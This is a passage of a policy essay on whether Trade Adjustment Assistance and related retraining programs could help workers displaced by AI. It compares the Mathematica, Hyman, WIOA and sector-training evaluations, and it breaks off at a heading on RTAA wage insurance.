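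One way to find out whether AI caused a layoff is to ask the employer. New York now requires firms giving notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI was the cause, as Andrew Dunn, a law student at Harvard, describes in an article on labor policy. The state's rules apply only to employers with at least 50 workers, and only when a layoff affects a third of the workforce or 250 people at one site. Ticking a box takes employers little effort, but they may not answer accurately. Some will want to avoid blame, while others may prefer to tell investors that they cut jobs because of AI rather than falling orders. If a benefit depended on the answer, workers would also have a reason to dispute it.

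The Century Foundation would instead certify occupations. It reasoned that trade tends to hit a whole plant at once, whereas automation may eliminate only one or two bookkeepers at each of many firms, too few for a group petition. An independent board would publish a yearly list of occupations with unusual job losses that it could attribute largely to automation, and a local office would check whether a laid-off applicant came from one of them. The board would still have to determine why each occupation declined, though local officials would not have to do so for each layoff. The foundation's own list of the fastest-shrinking occupations included childcare workers and chief executives, neither of which scored high for automation. The same table listed 38 percent of a computer programmer's work as automatable, less than a retail salesperson's, but new computer science graduates now face one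 of the worst job markets.

None of these versions of certification would help the young people whom employers never hire. An official might show statistically that insurers overall are hiring fewer trainees than they would have without AI, but could not identify the applicants who would otherwise have been hired. Several of TAA's benefits would not fit those applicants anyway, because someone who has never held a steady job has no previous wage to insure and probably no unemployment benefits to extend.

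### Whether help reduced the backlash against trade

Kennedy's bargain depended on TAA making trade easier to accept. Equitable Growth describes three relevant studies by political scientists. Yotam Margalit used TAA petitions to locate layoffs that workers blamed on foreign competition, then studied their effect on the 2004 presidential election. The incumbent party lost more votes from these layoffs than from other job losses, and the effect was larger where the Labor Department had refused a greater share of applicants. Margalit checked whether this was because officials had refused more people in Democratic-leaning counties, and rejected that explanation.

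Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc followed American counties over 25 years and found that where more TAA petitions had succeeded, local firms and workers were less likely to ask the government for tariffs. Failed petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that counties with higher approval rates gave Donald Trump a modestly smaller share of the vote in both the 2016 Republican primary and the general election.

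All three findings agree, and trade damage alone can't easily explain Kim and Pelc's contrast between successful and failed petitions. But the studies compare places, and a county that wins many approvals may have stronger unions, which file petitions well and also influence how people vote. The results also concern only jobs lost to trade. Voters may react differently to jobs lost to software, and nobody has studied whether paying them for those losses would change their minds.

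### Should help depend on why the job was lost?

The main argument for TAA was that, in fairness, a government owes something extra to people who lose their jobs because of its own policy. The argument had support in both parties and kept the program alive through the Reagan administration's repeated attempts to abolish it. A narrow program can also spend more on each person. In 2019 TAA spent an average of $13,000 on each person it trained, compared with $2,861 in the general federal training program. State officials in the 1980s feared that a merger would lose the better benefits, and GAO gave a similar warning in 1992 about the first Bush administration's proposal to combine all programs for displaced workers.

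President Reagan objected in 1981 that it was unfair for the government to pay more to people who lost jobs to foreign competition than to neighbors who lost them to domestic competition. AI makes this objection stronger. Leibenluft argues that it would be perverse to give a well-paid professional replaced by AI much more than a low-wage worker laid off for some other reason. In practice, officials who have to establish the cause of a job loss take months and get many cases wrong. Leibenluft thinks the people who designed and ran TAA put more effort into keeping the wrong workers out than into getting the right ones in.

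One older, intermediate proposal would qualify everyone laid off from an industry if three petitions from that industry succeeded within 180 days. GAO's June 2007 testimony, *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, estimated that this could as much as double the number of eligible workers, but warned of design problems. Dunn suggests enrolling workers automatically when they receive a layoff notice. That would be fast, but the Century Foundation found that employers file the federal notices for only about half of plant closures, and the law does not cover small layoffs.

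The larger part of Leibenluft's proposal is better unemployment insurance and services for all displaced workers, whatever the cause. Workers in occupations or industries that officials had designated as high-risk would also qualify for extra help as soon as they lost their jobs, with little paperwork and a legal limit on how long approval could take. Some could get help before a layoff if they wanted to change careers early. He accepts that the extra help would reach some people whom AI had not harmed, and thinks helping them is worthwhile anyway.

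This seems the better design for AI because officials would no longer have to settle the hardest question, what caused a particular layoff, before providing basic help. They would still have to choose the high-risk occupations, but a worker they wrongly excluded would lose only the supplement. The main objection is the expense. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that giving TAA's extended income support to all displaced workers would add about $1.9 billion a year, when the whole program was spending roughly $200 million. The agency noted that the reasons for helping workers displaced by trade applied equally to everyone else who had lost a job for good, but almost nobody was proposing to pay for it.

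## Whether retraining under Trade Adjustment Assistance paid off

Most economists who evaluated TAA before 2018 concluded that its training did little for workers' pay. Equitable Growth's summary of the earlier studies includes two by the research firm Mathematica. The first, in 1981, compared workers who had started on TAA in 1976 with people who drew only unemployment insurance, and found that the program did little to reduce participants' losses. The second, of workers from the late 1980s, found no substantial gain in trainees' earnings over three years. In 2011, Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci found no sign that TAA helped its recipients as a whole to find work. Recipients who trained were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find work than those who did not, but this may only reflect who chose to train.

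Two later evaluations used better data, and they disagree even about whether TAA left workers better or worse off.

### Mathematica's four-year comparison

The Labor Department commissioned the larger of the two studies in 2004 from Mathematica and another research firm, Social Policy Research Associates. The evaluators could not assign workers to TAA at random, because every certified worker had a legal right to help. Instead they started with workers from 26 states whose petitions the department had approved between November 2005 and October 2006, and selected the roughly half who went on to use a substantial TAA service. They matched these workers with similar manufacturing workers in the same areas who had claimed unemployment insurance at about the same time but did not qualify for TAA.

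The researchers estimated how likely each person was to participate in TAA, based on characteristics such as age, schooling, health, past earnings and years in the job. They then paired participants with non-participants who had similar estimated likelihoods. Interviewers telephoned both groups about two and a half years after the layoff and again nearly two years later.

TAA clearly increased participation in education and training. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, report that participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, compared with 6 weeks for the comparison group. They also report that 51 percent of participants earned a credential, compared with 21 percent of the comparison group.

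The credentials did not raise pay within four years. In the fourth year, participants worked about as many weeks as the comparison group (33 against 35) but earned about $3,300 less. Of those who had taken occupational training and were working that year, only 37 percent worked in the occupation they had trained for. The share was above half for those trained as healthcare practitioners and about a third for those trained in office support. Younger participants had roughly caught up with their comparison group by the middle of the third year, but older ones had not by the end of the fourth.

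In *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, D'Amico and Schochet (2012) estimated that TAA had a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. Participants themselves bore $26,837 of this, and the rest of society bore $26,965. The program had a net cost mainly because participants spent an average of 80 weeks in it and then earned less when they went back to work. To come out ahead, they would have had to earn $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement. The estimate excludes any benefit from TAA making free trade policies easier to pass, and D'Amico and Schochet thought that even a modest contribution to passing them would have outweighed the costs.

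### Hyman's comparison of lenient and strict investigators

In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) compared workers whose petitions happened to be handled by different Labor Department investigators. He linked the petitions to Census Bureau records of quarterly pay in 24 states and the District of Columbia from 1990 to 2011. The records cover about 300,000 displaced workers, and his main estimates use the 177,000 with a steady work history.

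Supervisors assigned petitions mainly by workload, but they also considered an investigator's experience with a company or industry. An investigator who handled mostly textile plants would therefore see different workers from one who handled aircraft. To account for this, Hyman compared petitions within the same narrow industry and adjusted for the quarter in which they arrived and how much each investigator specialized. He measured an investigator's leniency as the approval rate on their other cases. A petition assigned to an investigator who was 10 percentage points more lenient was about 6 percentage points more likely to be approved.

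The gain from approval is then a ratio. Working back from Hyman's results, workers whose investigator was 10 points more lenient earned about $615 a year more on average after the training period, so

$$\text{gain per approval} = \frac{\text{extra earnings per worker}}{\text{extra approvals per worker}} = \frac{\$615}{0.06} \approx \$10{,}250 \text{ a year}$$

Once Hyman accounts for industry and specialization, there is good evidence that chance decided who got a lenient investigator. Workers with lenient and strict investigators had similar ages, schooling and past earnings, and investigators with heavy caseloads were no more lenient than others. When Hyman ran the same calculation on earnings before the layoff, the result was $334 a year, indistinguishable from zero.

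Nobody can directly test whether investigators affected workers only through their decisions. For example, lenient investigators might also have worked faster, getting workers into training sooner.

The ratio also requires a lenient investigator to approve every petition that a strict one would. If one investigator favored shoe factories and another favored steel mills, the ratio would subtract the effect on some workers from the effect on others. Hyman found that leniency raised approval in every subgroup, which supports the condition but doesn't prove it.

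As with any such design, the result applies only to borderline petitions. Hyman could also match only about 13 percent of the plants that petitioned in these years, and the matched plants were mostly stand-alone factories in rural areas.

### How long the new job has to last

Approved workers earned less than comparable workers who were turned down during the years when many of those approved were training, but then earned more for most of a decade. The table gives Hyman's estimate for each year, in 2010 dollars, with years counted from the year of the Labor Department's decision.

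| Year | Effect of approval on earnings | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$8,117 | −$8,117 |
| 1 | −$2,658 | −$10,776 |
| 2 | +$6,350 | −$4,425 |
| 3 | +$9,259 | +$4,834 |
| 4 | +$8,715 | +$13,549 |
| 5 | +$7,187 | +$20,736 |
| 6 | +$8,375 | +$29,110 |
| 7 | +$7,948 | +$37,059 |
| 8 | +$4,845 | +$41,904 |
| 9 | +$5,013 | +$46,917 |
| 10 | +$979 | +$47,896 |

Hyman rounds the final total to $50,000, and the Census Bureau's 2022 edition of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* gives the same figure.

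If a worker follows this path exactly, but demand for her new occupation collapses and it pays her nothing extra from year three on, she recovers only $6,350 of the $10,776 she gave up. That leaves her $4,425 worse off than if she had never trained. If the collapse comes in year five, she is $13,549 ahead. If it never comes, she gains the full $47,896, although the yearly gain has almost disappeared by year ten.

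The government also pays tuition, which averaged about $6,200 a year. Two years of tuition would use up nearly all of the $13,549. For the worker and the government together, training therefore breaks even only if the new job keeps its advantage for about three years after the course ends. This leaves out the cost of raising taxes.

### Where the gains came from and why they faded

Hyman roughly estimates that two-thirds of the earnings gain came from steadier work and one-third from higher pay. Approved workers had a job for about eight more weeks a year than workers who were refused.

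The gains were almost twice as large in counties with above-median unemployment. Approved workers there were about 20 percentage points more likely than refused workers to take a job in another commuting zone, and 28 points more likely to change industry. In counties with lower unemployment, approval had no clear effect on either. The overall gains closely track those of people who moved or changed industry, but those people chose to do so and might have done well anyway.

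Schochet and colleagues, by contrast, found that TAA had very small effects on mobility. The results could differ partly because Hyman's records show where a person's employer is, so someone who commutes to the next zone counts as having moved.

The yearly gain peaked at $9,259 in year three and was under $1,000 by year ten. Hyman attributes the decline to the skills going out of date. Most trainees took short vocational courses, and he found no effect on formal education. He reports that the gains faded only in states where training was shorter than usual.

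His yearly figures only partly support that last point. In short-training states, the gain fell from $12,371 in year three to $4,279 in year nine. In long-training states, it lasted longer but still fell from about $9,600 in year seven to $5,777 in year nine. The breakdown by state ends that year, a year before the overall gain disappears. Workers who were refused assistance may also have caught up over time, so the gain could have shrunk without the skills losing any value.

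Workers in short-training states gained a total of about $58,600 through year nine, compared with $43,300 in long-training states. They lost less during the course and gained more just after it. If the new job's advantage had ended before year three, workers in short-training states would still have been $5,000 ahead, while those in long-training states would have been $9,000 behind. Many of these estimates are imprecise, and states that offer long courses differ in other ways. Still, the estimates suggest that short courses are better for anyone who can't tell how long an occupation will last. D'Amico and Schochet found that the length of training made no apparent difference to later jobs and pay, though people who started sooner did better.

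### Why the two evaluations disagree

Mathematica's evaluation covered only four years, and about 90 percent of the total gain Hyman estimated came after that. If Mathematica's participants had gone on to make the gains Hyman found for years five through eleven, those gains would be worth about $34,000, discounted at the evaluators' 4 percent rate. That would more than cover the participants' own loss, before tax, but would still leave society with a net loss of about $20,000.

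The length of follow-up can't explain everything, because the studies already differ in the fourth year. Hyman's approved workers were then earning $9,259 more than refused workers, while Mathematica's participants were earning $3,300 less than their comparison group. (Hyman counts from the decision and Mathematica from the claim for unemployment benefits, so the years don't line up exactly.)

The Great Recession is one likely reason, because about half of Mathematica's trainees finished their courses after it began, whereas most people in the comparison group had gone back to work before it. D'Amico and Schochet could not say how much this mattered. High local unemployment didn't shrink the gains in Hyman's data, but leaving a weak county helps only if other places are hiring, and in 2009 few were. Hyman's records also end in 2011, so anyone he followed for ten years got a decision by 2001.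 The later gains he found therefore come from people who lost their jobs in the 1990s or soon after, and may not apply to the 2005 group at all.

Selection probably matters most in the fourth year. Mathematica's main comparison group includes many unemployment insurance claimants who found work within weeks, and such people seldom enter TAA. When the evaluators compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, the fourth-year earnings gap disappeared and participants worked about three weeks more. The extra annual pay participants needed from year five on to come out ahead also fell, from $2,124 to $757. D'Amico and Schochet treat this comparison as an upper bound, since TAA itself encourages people to use up their benefits.

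A simple comparison of approved and refused workers can be misleading. When Hyman compared the two groups within the same industries, TAA appeared to lower earnings by $964 a year. When he instead estimated the effect using which investigator handled each case, he found a gain of $10,256 in the same data.

The $10,256 should not be taken literally, because its margin of error runs from about $300 to $20,200 and it is higher than any of the single-year estimates in the table. It also averages over everyone approved, including the many who never enrolled. Mathematica found that eligible workers who stayed out of the program earned about the same as their comparison group over two years. If only half of approved workers took part and the others gained nothing, each participant must have gained about $96,000, or three and a half years of previous pay. Hyman treats low take-up as a reason to think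 he has understated the benefit to people who trained, but it could equally mean that the estimate is too high.

Crowd-out could inflate the result too. Hyman thinks workers' movement into other areas and industries makes this less likely, but he didn't test it directly. TAA probably raised the earnings of borderline applicants, but by less than $50,000. The loss Mathematica estimated is probably too large because of when its study began and ended.

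### Whether the public got its money back

Hyman measured cost-effectiveness with an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which later gains exactly repay earlier costs. For workers, whose only cost was lost earnings, the return was 49.5 percent a year. Society's return depends on how much each dollar of tax harms the economy, for example by discouraging work.

| Harm per dollar of tax | Society's return per year |
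|---|---|
| None | 17.0% |
| 25 cents | 9.1% |
| 50 cents | 4.0% |
| 75 cents | 0% |
| $1 | −3.0% |

Hyman's main range is 0 to 9.1 percent. He considers it conservative because many eligible workers never took part and TAA may have kept some people off disability benefits. The extra taxes workers paid did not cover the program's cost.

He also puts the marginal value of public funds at 1.14, but this figure is uncertain. The benefit in the calculation, $43,398, equals the discounted gains from year two to year ten and leaves out the earnings that workers gave up in the first two years. Subtracting those earnings lowers the figure to about 0.86. The calculation also leaves out the income support that workers received, and including it would raise the figure again.

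### Which gains would carry over to AI displacement

Between 2001 and 2007, TAA trainees most often aimed to become computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides. The first three are office jobs built around tasks that AI can now do, so training for them would be a poor choice for a claims processor today, though it was a sensible one for a factory worker in 2005. The last two are healthcare support jobs, and Mathematica found that only about a third of trainees in that field were working in the occupation they had trained for.

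The third of the earnings gain from retraining that came from higher pay is more vulnerable, because it lasts only if employers keep paying extra for the new skill. The two-thirds that came from steadier work might hold up better if trainees move into occupations that are still hiring. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees from exposed occupations gained mainly by moving to less exposed ones. Moving to another area would probably help less than it did after trade layoffs, because if AI displaces office workers in every city at once, few places will have a much stronger job market.

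The result also depends on income support. The median extended TAA payment was about $15,000 per year of receipt, twice the median spent on training. Hyman credits the training for the gains because the gains lasted longer in states with longer training and approved workers showed no sign of delaying their job search. But approval gave workers access to both benefits, so his design can't separate their effects.

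In Mathematica's study, participants who drew income support without TAA-funded training had lower employment and earnings than their comparison group for all four years. This suggests income support alone does not raise earnings, but it doesn't show that training would work without it. Approved workers in Hyman's study gave up, on average, about 40 percent of a year's previous pay. At that rate, a claims processor who earned $50,000 would give up $20,000, and ordinary unemployment insurance would run out long before she finished a two-year course. Many people in her position would probably drop out or never start.

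The workers Hyman studied were about 44 years old on average, and only 12 percent had a college degree. He left out anyone who had earned more than $50,000 in any year before the petition. The workers in his sample resemble the millions of clerical workers who have no degree and hold jobs exposed to AI much more than they resemble programmers or lawyers.

A professional earning $90,000 who gave up the same 40 percent of her pay would lose about $36,000. If her later gains matched in dollars those Hyman found, she would take longer to break even, until year six. Her gains might be larger because her pay was higher, but we can't tell from Hyman's data.

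## Training for jobs in demand and for workers exposed to AI

TAA paid for a course and left workers to find a job afterwards, and most trainees who found work did so outside the occupation they had trained for. In a sector program, the training provider, usually a nonprofit, first picks an industry that is hiring and asks employers there what skills they need. It then screens applicants, trains the ones it accepts for particular jobs and helps them get hired. Researchers have tested several of these programs by using a lottery to decide which applicants get in, so the evidence on them is stronger than any for TAA.

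Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) reviewed the trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after training. The gains lasted at least 5 years at Year Up, 6 in WorkAdvance and 11 at Project QUEST, a San Antonio program that trains people mostly for health care jobs. In WorkAdvance, the gains came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations. A program that places its graduates with well-paying employers might therefore restore some of the employer premium that ordinary retraining can't. But some of the gains may have come from crowding out other workers, which these trials can't detect.

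### Per Scholas

The sector program with the most evidence is Per Scholas, a nonprofit that began in the Bronx and trains low-income adults for computer support jobs. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) describes two trials of the program. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, paid for the long-term follow-up of the second. In the first trial, the 15-week course ran 30 to 35 hours a week and prepared people for the A+ certificate, an industry qualification in repairing computers and fixing network problems.

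That trial randomly assigned 443 applicants either to Per Scholas or to a comparison group whose members could still take other courses. In the second year, people offered a place earned an average of $19,343, 32 percent more than the comparison group's $14,680. Over both years, the gain was about 15 percent and not statistically significant, because the trainees had earned less during the course. The earnings are self-reported, and the researchers couldn't reach 22 percent of the sample.

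The second trial was larger and used official wage records, which covered 99 percent of the sample. It enrolled 700 applicants between 2011 and 2013 and was one of four sites in an experiment called WorkAdvance, which also coached graduates after they found work. The averages below include everyone offered a place, whether or not they finished the course, and everyone without a job.

| Year after the lottery | Offered a place | Comparison group | Difference |
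|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | $5,123 |
| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | $5,466 |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | $2,486 |
| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | $1,971 |
| All ten years | $304,500 | $262,500 | $42,000 |

Per Scholas spent $5,754 on each participant, so the ten-year gain was about seven times the cost before discounting. The gain is close to Hyman's ten-year estimate for TAA approval, although TAA training usually took much longer. Workers in Hyman's study were still behind two years after the decision, while trainees in the first Per Scholas trial were probably ahead by then, though that estimate is imprecise.

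The differences in years nine and ten are too small to distinguish from zero. Arnold Ventures notes that this could be chance, because estimates become less precise as people's earnings spread out. If the fading is real, it happened because the comparison group caught up. Its average earnings rose by about $3,500 between years eight and nine, while the program group's rose by about $500. AI can't explain much of this, because the ninth year for people who entered the lottery between mid-2011 and mid-2013 ended by mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. A more likely cause is the hiring boom after the pandemic, which raised pay for many low-wage workers who had never trained.

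### The other WorkAdvance sites

WorkAdvance also tested the approach in Brooklyn, Tulsa and northeast Ohio, with training for environmental cleanup, transportation, manufacturing and health care jobs. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the four sites had 1,293 people in the program group and 1,271 in the comparison group. MDRC, the research organization that evaluated the program, found higher average earnings in year seven only at Per Scholas, though the Brooklyn and Ohio programs increased the share of people earning at least $40,000. No site had a clear effect on employment.

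MDRC's *Long-Term Effects of a Sectoral Advancement Strategy* nevertheless reports that benefits exceeded costs at all four sites, for participants, government and society. That result presumably counts earnings gains that could be due to chance, so it deserves less weight than the yearly comparisons. Per Scholas is unlikely to have done best of the four by luck alone, because it had already succeeded in the earlier trial. But both of its trials took place in the Bronx, and a trial at its other sites is still under way. Early results in WorkAdvance were best where the provider had the most experience of sector training and followed employers' needs most closely, and a government can't buy either of those quickly.

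### Whether the computer jobs are still hiring

Per Scholas prepared people to work as help desk and field technicians. Field technicians handle equipment, but much help desk work is answering routine questions, which AI can also do. The available hiring figures cover more than these two jobs. According to Work Shift, a news site about education and work, updated payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues shows that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations is now 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed work, compared with 13 percent in the summer of 2025. Athreya (2026), who directs research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, sees smaller effects on hiring so far in *AI’s Impact on Labor and Hiring*.

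The weak market for young people is more worrying for Year Up, which trains low-income 18- to 24-year-olds for a full year for jobs in information technology and finance. A February 2026 summary by Arnold Ventures reports a trial of 2,544 people at eight urban sites, in which the program raised earnings in the seventh year by 30 percent, or $8,251. Those participants must have started by 2019, and hiring has since weakened most in the kinds of entry-level jobs the program prepares people for. Sector programs have one advantage over college courses, because their staff talk to employers constantly and should notice early when they stop hiring. The staff could then switch to another industry, though they would need new contacts there.

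None of these trials studied displaced office workers. Applicants to the first Per Scholas trial had earned an average of $10,833 in the previous year. The program also turns away people who could easily find work without it, which might include a claims processor with ten years of experience. If she got in and earned about $41,000, the program group's average in year seven, she would still make $9,000 less than her old salary, though the same job could be a promotion for a low-paid worker. The $41,000 average includes people without jobs, so graduates in steady work earned more.

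### What federal training did for workers from exposed jobs

Most government-funded training in the United States comes through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014. About 500,000 people a year take part in its two main programs, one for low-income adults and one for displaced workers, according to *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy 2026). Around 200,000 of them receive training vouchers, at a total cost of about $500 million. They choose from more than 75,000 courses without data that would let them compare results. Less than 10 percent of the training includes paid work on the job, and 2 percent consists of apprenticeships.

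In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman and colleagues compared people who trained under WIOA with people who received only help with their job search. The first version, from August 2025, started with 1.67 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023. The records include occupations for only 22 percent of these, so the main estimates use 108,215. The researchers matched each trainee with someone who had not trained but had left the program in the same year and came from the same broad occupation group and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. Among the people who met these criteria, they chose the one most similar to the trainee in age, sex, schooling, location and use of public benefits.

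Hyman and colleagues would match a customer service representative who completed a course in 2022 with another office worker who had similar exposure and left the program that year after receiving only job-search help. The gap between their later earnings is the estimated return to training. The matching did not use earlier pay, but the two groups had similar pay in the three quarters before the program, which is some reassurance that they were comparable.

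After training, people from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the workers they were matched with, a gain of about 14 percent. The return was about a third higher for trainees from less exposed occupations. People who trained for an AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than the $1,470. That comparison probably understates how much less people gain by training for exposed work, because the $1,470 average includes people who trained for another exposed occupation.

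The revised version uses 1.9 million training periods through 2024, according to one version of its abstract. Hyman and colleagues now report that workers from exposed occupations gained about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024, while workers from less exposed occupations had high returns throughout. In 2025 they emphasized the tight labor market, in which employers short of staff may have taken training certificates more seriously. They now attribute the increase mainly to trainees moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI.

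If trainees did well because employers were short of workers, the gain would shrink in the slow hiring market that displaced workers face now. The gain could last if trainees did well because they left jobs exposed to AI, as long as other occupations keep hiring. Both explanations could be true, since a cashier can become a truck driver only when trucking companies want drivers.

The $3,000 figure is also surprisingly large, since it comes to $12,000 a year from vouchers that cost about $2,500 each. The largest yearly gain in the table for Per Scholas was $5,466, or about $7,000 if all of it went to the 78.5 percent who completed the course. Average providers are unlikely to outperform a carefully run program by that much, so the people who trained probably had better prospects in ways that the matching did not account for. The earnings records also stop three quarters after training, which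 is too soon to show whether the gains last.

### The same records and a different answer

Jacobs and Canedy, working at Google DeepMind and the Forecasting Research Institute, used the same federal records and reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They scored more than 23 million periods of participation, most of them between 2017 and 2023, with an index that combines pay and the nature of the work:

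$$I = 0.5\,W - 0.25\,C - 0.25\,M$$

Here $W$ is the change in pay, and $C$ and $M$ are the changes in how routine the worker's mental and manual tasks are. All three are on a common scale, so a worker who returns to the same job at the same pay scores zero, and one who moves to better-paid, less routine work scores above zero.

The typical score was almost exactly zero. About 27 percent of participants returned to their old occupation and 45 percent to their old industry. People who trained did slightly better, mostly because of pay. Jacobs and Canedy describe the change in trainees' tasks as a slight improvement, but in the formula a positive change in $C$ or $M$ means more routine work, and the published averages add up only if the changes are read that way. Trainees therefore moved, on average, into slightly more routine manual work. Their most common new occupation was heavy truck driving,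 at 16 percent.

The 23 million figure is of little use for judging training, because less than 5 percent of participants received any. The others received job matching, counseling or similar help. The records also rarely include a person's occupation both before and after the program, so Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the occupation-based index for only about 230,000 people, or 1 percent.

Jacobs and Canedy suspect that much of the pay gain is mean reversion. Earnings often fall before people enter training, a pattern called an Ashenfelter dip, and tend to recover even without a course. Before they entered, trainees had been earning roughly half as much as other participants. To test this explanation, Jacobs and Canedy matched 64,527 trainees with similar people who had not trained. The estimated effect of training on the index was −0.009, close to zero. For 1,483 apprentices, it was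 0.038.

Part of the conflict with Hyman and colleagues comes from the choice of outcome. The index measures pay on a logarithmic scale that runs from the lowest to the highest pay in the data. If those are $100 and $25,000 a quarter, a 14 percent raise adds only about 0.012 to the index. Before matching, the routineness of trainees' manual work rose by 0.05 more than that of other participants, which lowers the index by 0.0125. A worker who became a truck driver and earned 14 percent more could score about zero, so the near-zero result doesn't show that training failed to raise pay.

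The two studies also compare different people. Hyman and colleagues kept only those with earnings in all six quarters around the program, and their trainees had averaged about $40,000 a year beforehand. Jacobs and Canedy's trainees had been earning something like $10,000 a year. Recovery from a bad patch is likely to be a much larger part of the story for the second group. (Hyman and colleagues report that including people with gaps in their earnings barely changed their estimates.)

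Matching should remove mean reversion if the trainee and her match were having equally bad years. But the federal records cover only the three quarters before the program, too short a period to distinguish a normally well-paid worker in a slump from someone whose pay is always low. A caseworker could often tell the difference, and might steer the normally well-paid worker into training. Jacobs and Canedy also lacked enough good matches. They used the same comparison people repeatedly, and they could predict fairly well from the records who would train, a sign that the groups differed.

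The share of participants with a positive score fell from 65 percent in the 2020 program year to 48 percent in 2023, even though Hyman and colleagues found the largest returns to training around that time. Almost none of those participants had trained. If people who received only job-search help were doing worse, the gap between them and trainees could have widened without training becoming more useful. This can't be the full explanation, since the 2025 version of their paper shows that trainees' own earnings after the program were higher in recent years.

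Hyman and colleagues' estimate of the effect on pay is more informative, because they measured pay in dollars and compared people with steadier work histories, but it is probably still too high. Jacobs and Canedy cite older randomized trials of government training that found no significant effect on employment or earnings. Their positive result for apprenticeships is consistent with the sector trials, where employers were also closely involved. But apprentices already have an employer who chose them, and they were on average eight years younger than other participants.

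### Retraining in Denmark and Austria

Hyman and colleagues could not repeat Hyman's TAA comparison of strict and lenient officials because their American records do not identify the caseworker who decided whether a person could train. Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2023) could make this comparison in *What Works for the Unemployed?* because Danish records identify caseworkers, job seekers are assigned to them more or less by chance, and some send many more people to classroom training than others. Training raised employment by about 25 percent two years after the job loss, partly by helping people change occupation. The gains were larger for people whose old jobs were exposed to offshoring. A simple comparison of trainees with other job seekers made training look less effective, as Hyman also found for TAA.

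Another Danish study, *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2023), followed workers who could no longer do their old jobs after being physically injured in accidents at work. It estimated the effect of a degree by comparing workers whose earlier vocational training made them eligible for a degree course with workers who were not eligible. Those who retrained typically chose subjects related to their old trade and moved into work that depended less on physical strength. They went on to earn 25 percent more than before the accident, while similar workers without the degree often stayed on disability benefits. The study estimates that the retraining subsidies paid for themselves four times over.

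Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer (2021), in *Automation, Unemployment, and the Role of Labor Market Training*, found that unemployed Austrians from occupations at high risk of automation were less likely to find a job, and that courses from the public employment service offset some of this disadvantage. The Austrian comparison depends more on statistical adjustment than the Danish ones, but all three studies suggest that training can help people whose old work has disappeared.

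The injured workers are the closest parallel to people whose occupation AI has taken over, because neither group can return to their old work. But the injured workers moved into desk work, which AI now threatens. A bricklayer with a damaged back could study construction management and use his knowledge of building sites in an office job. A claims processor would need a course that builds on her knowledge of insurance and leads to work AI can't do, and such a course is much harder to think of.

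### When office work is the exposed part

Retraining has often moved people from manual work into offices, as it did for many TAA trainees in the 2000s. WIOA trainees are already moving in the opposite direction. Jacobs and Canedy found that after truck driving, the largest new occupations among trainees included registered nursing (5.2 percent), practical nursing (4.8 percent), and medical assisting (3.1 percent). The share in customer service fell from 4.2 to 3.2 percent.

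Hyman and colleagues found similar routes. Former customer service representatives mostly moved into physical work such as truck driving and moving goods. Nursing assistants raised their pay by becoming registered nurses, with little change in their AI exposure. These trainees gained by getting past a licensing barrier that also limits how many people can follow them.

Hyman and colleagues also classify 25 to 40 percent of occupations as "AI retrainable," meaning that people who leave them and retrain tend to earn more in work that is more exposed to AI. Legal occupations, mostly paralegals, rank highest. Many of the paralegals in the data became insurance claims clerks. These moves count as successes under the index because both pay and exposure rose, but they put the paralegals in the kind of job that the claims processor has just lost. The first version's data end in 2023, so they show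 that employers paid more for exposed work then, but give little indication of whether they still will in 2028.

The workers who most need to change occupations may be the least able to do so. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimate that 6.1 million Americans, or 4.2 percent of the workers they studied, are in highly exposed occupations where workers also have little capacity to adjust. Most are in clerical and administrative jobs. Retraining is also harder for older workers. In the WIOA records, 65 percent of participants in their early twenties had a positive score, compared with 47 percent of those in their early sixties, though younger workers' pay tends to rise faster even without training.

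For the claims processor, the realistic choices are therefore a short course for a job such as medical assistant, probably at lower pay, or a longer one for a licensed job such as nursing. To train as a nurse she would need income support, which WIOA vouchers don't provide, and she would start with less relevant experience than a nursing assistant, who already knows hospital work. Truck driving pays reasonably well and takes weeks to learn, but not everyone can do it, and software may eventually replace truck drivers too.

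Professionals are even harder to advise. Karen Ni, an economist who worked with Hyman, warned in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) against generalizing from these trainees, who mostly had lower incomes. A lawyer or an analyst who left exposed work for a less exposed job would usually take a large pay cut. A program that replaces part of the lost pay could help them more than a course.

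## Wage insurance for trade-displaced Americans over 50

TAA also paid older workers who took jobs with lower wages than the ones they had lost. Congress began this wage insurance as a pilot in 2002, and in 2009 replaced it with a more generous version called Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA). More than 30,000 people received RTAA payments between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each. RTAA has since closed, and the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's guide for workers, *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, lists it as unavailable.

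### What RTAA paid

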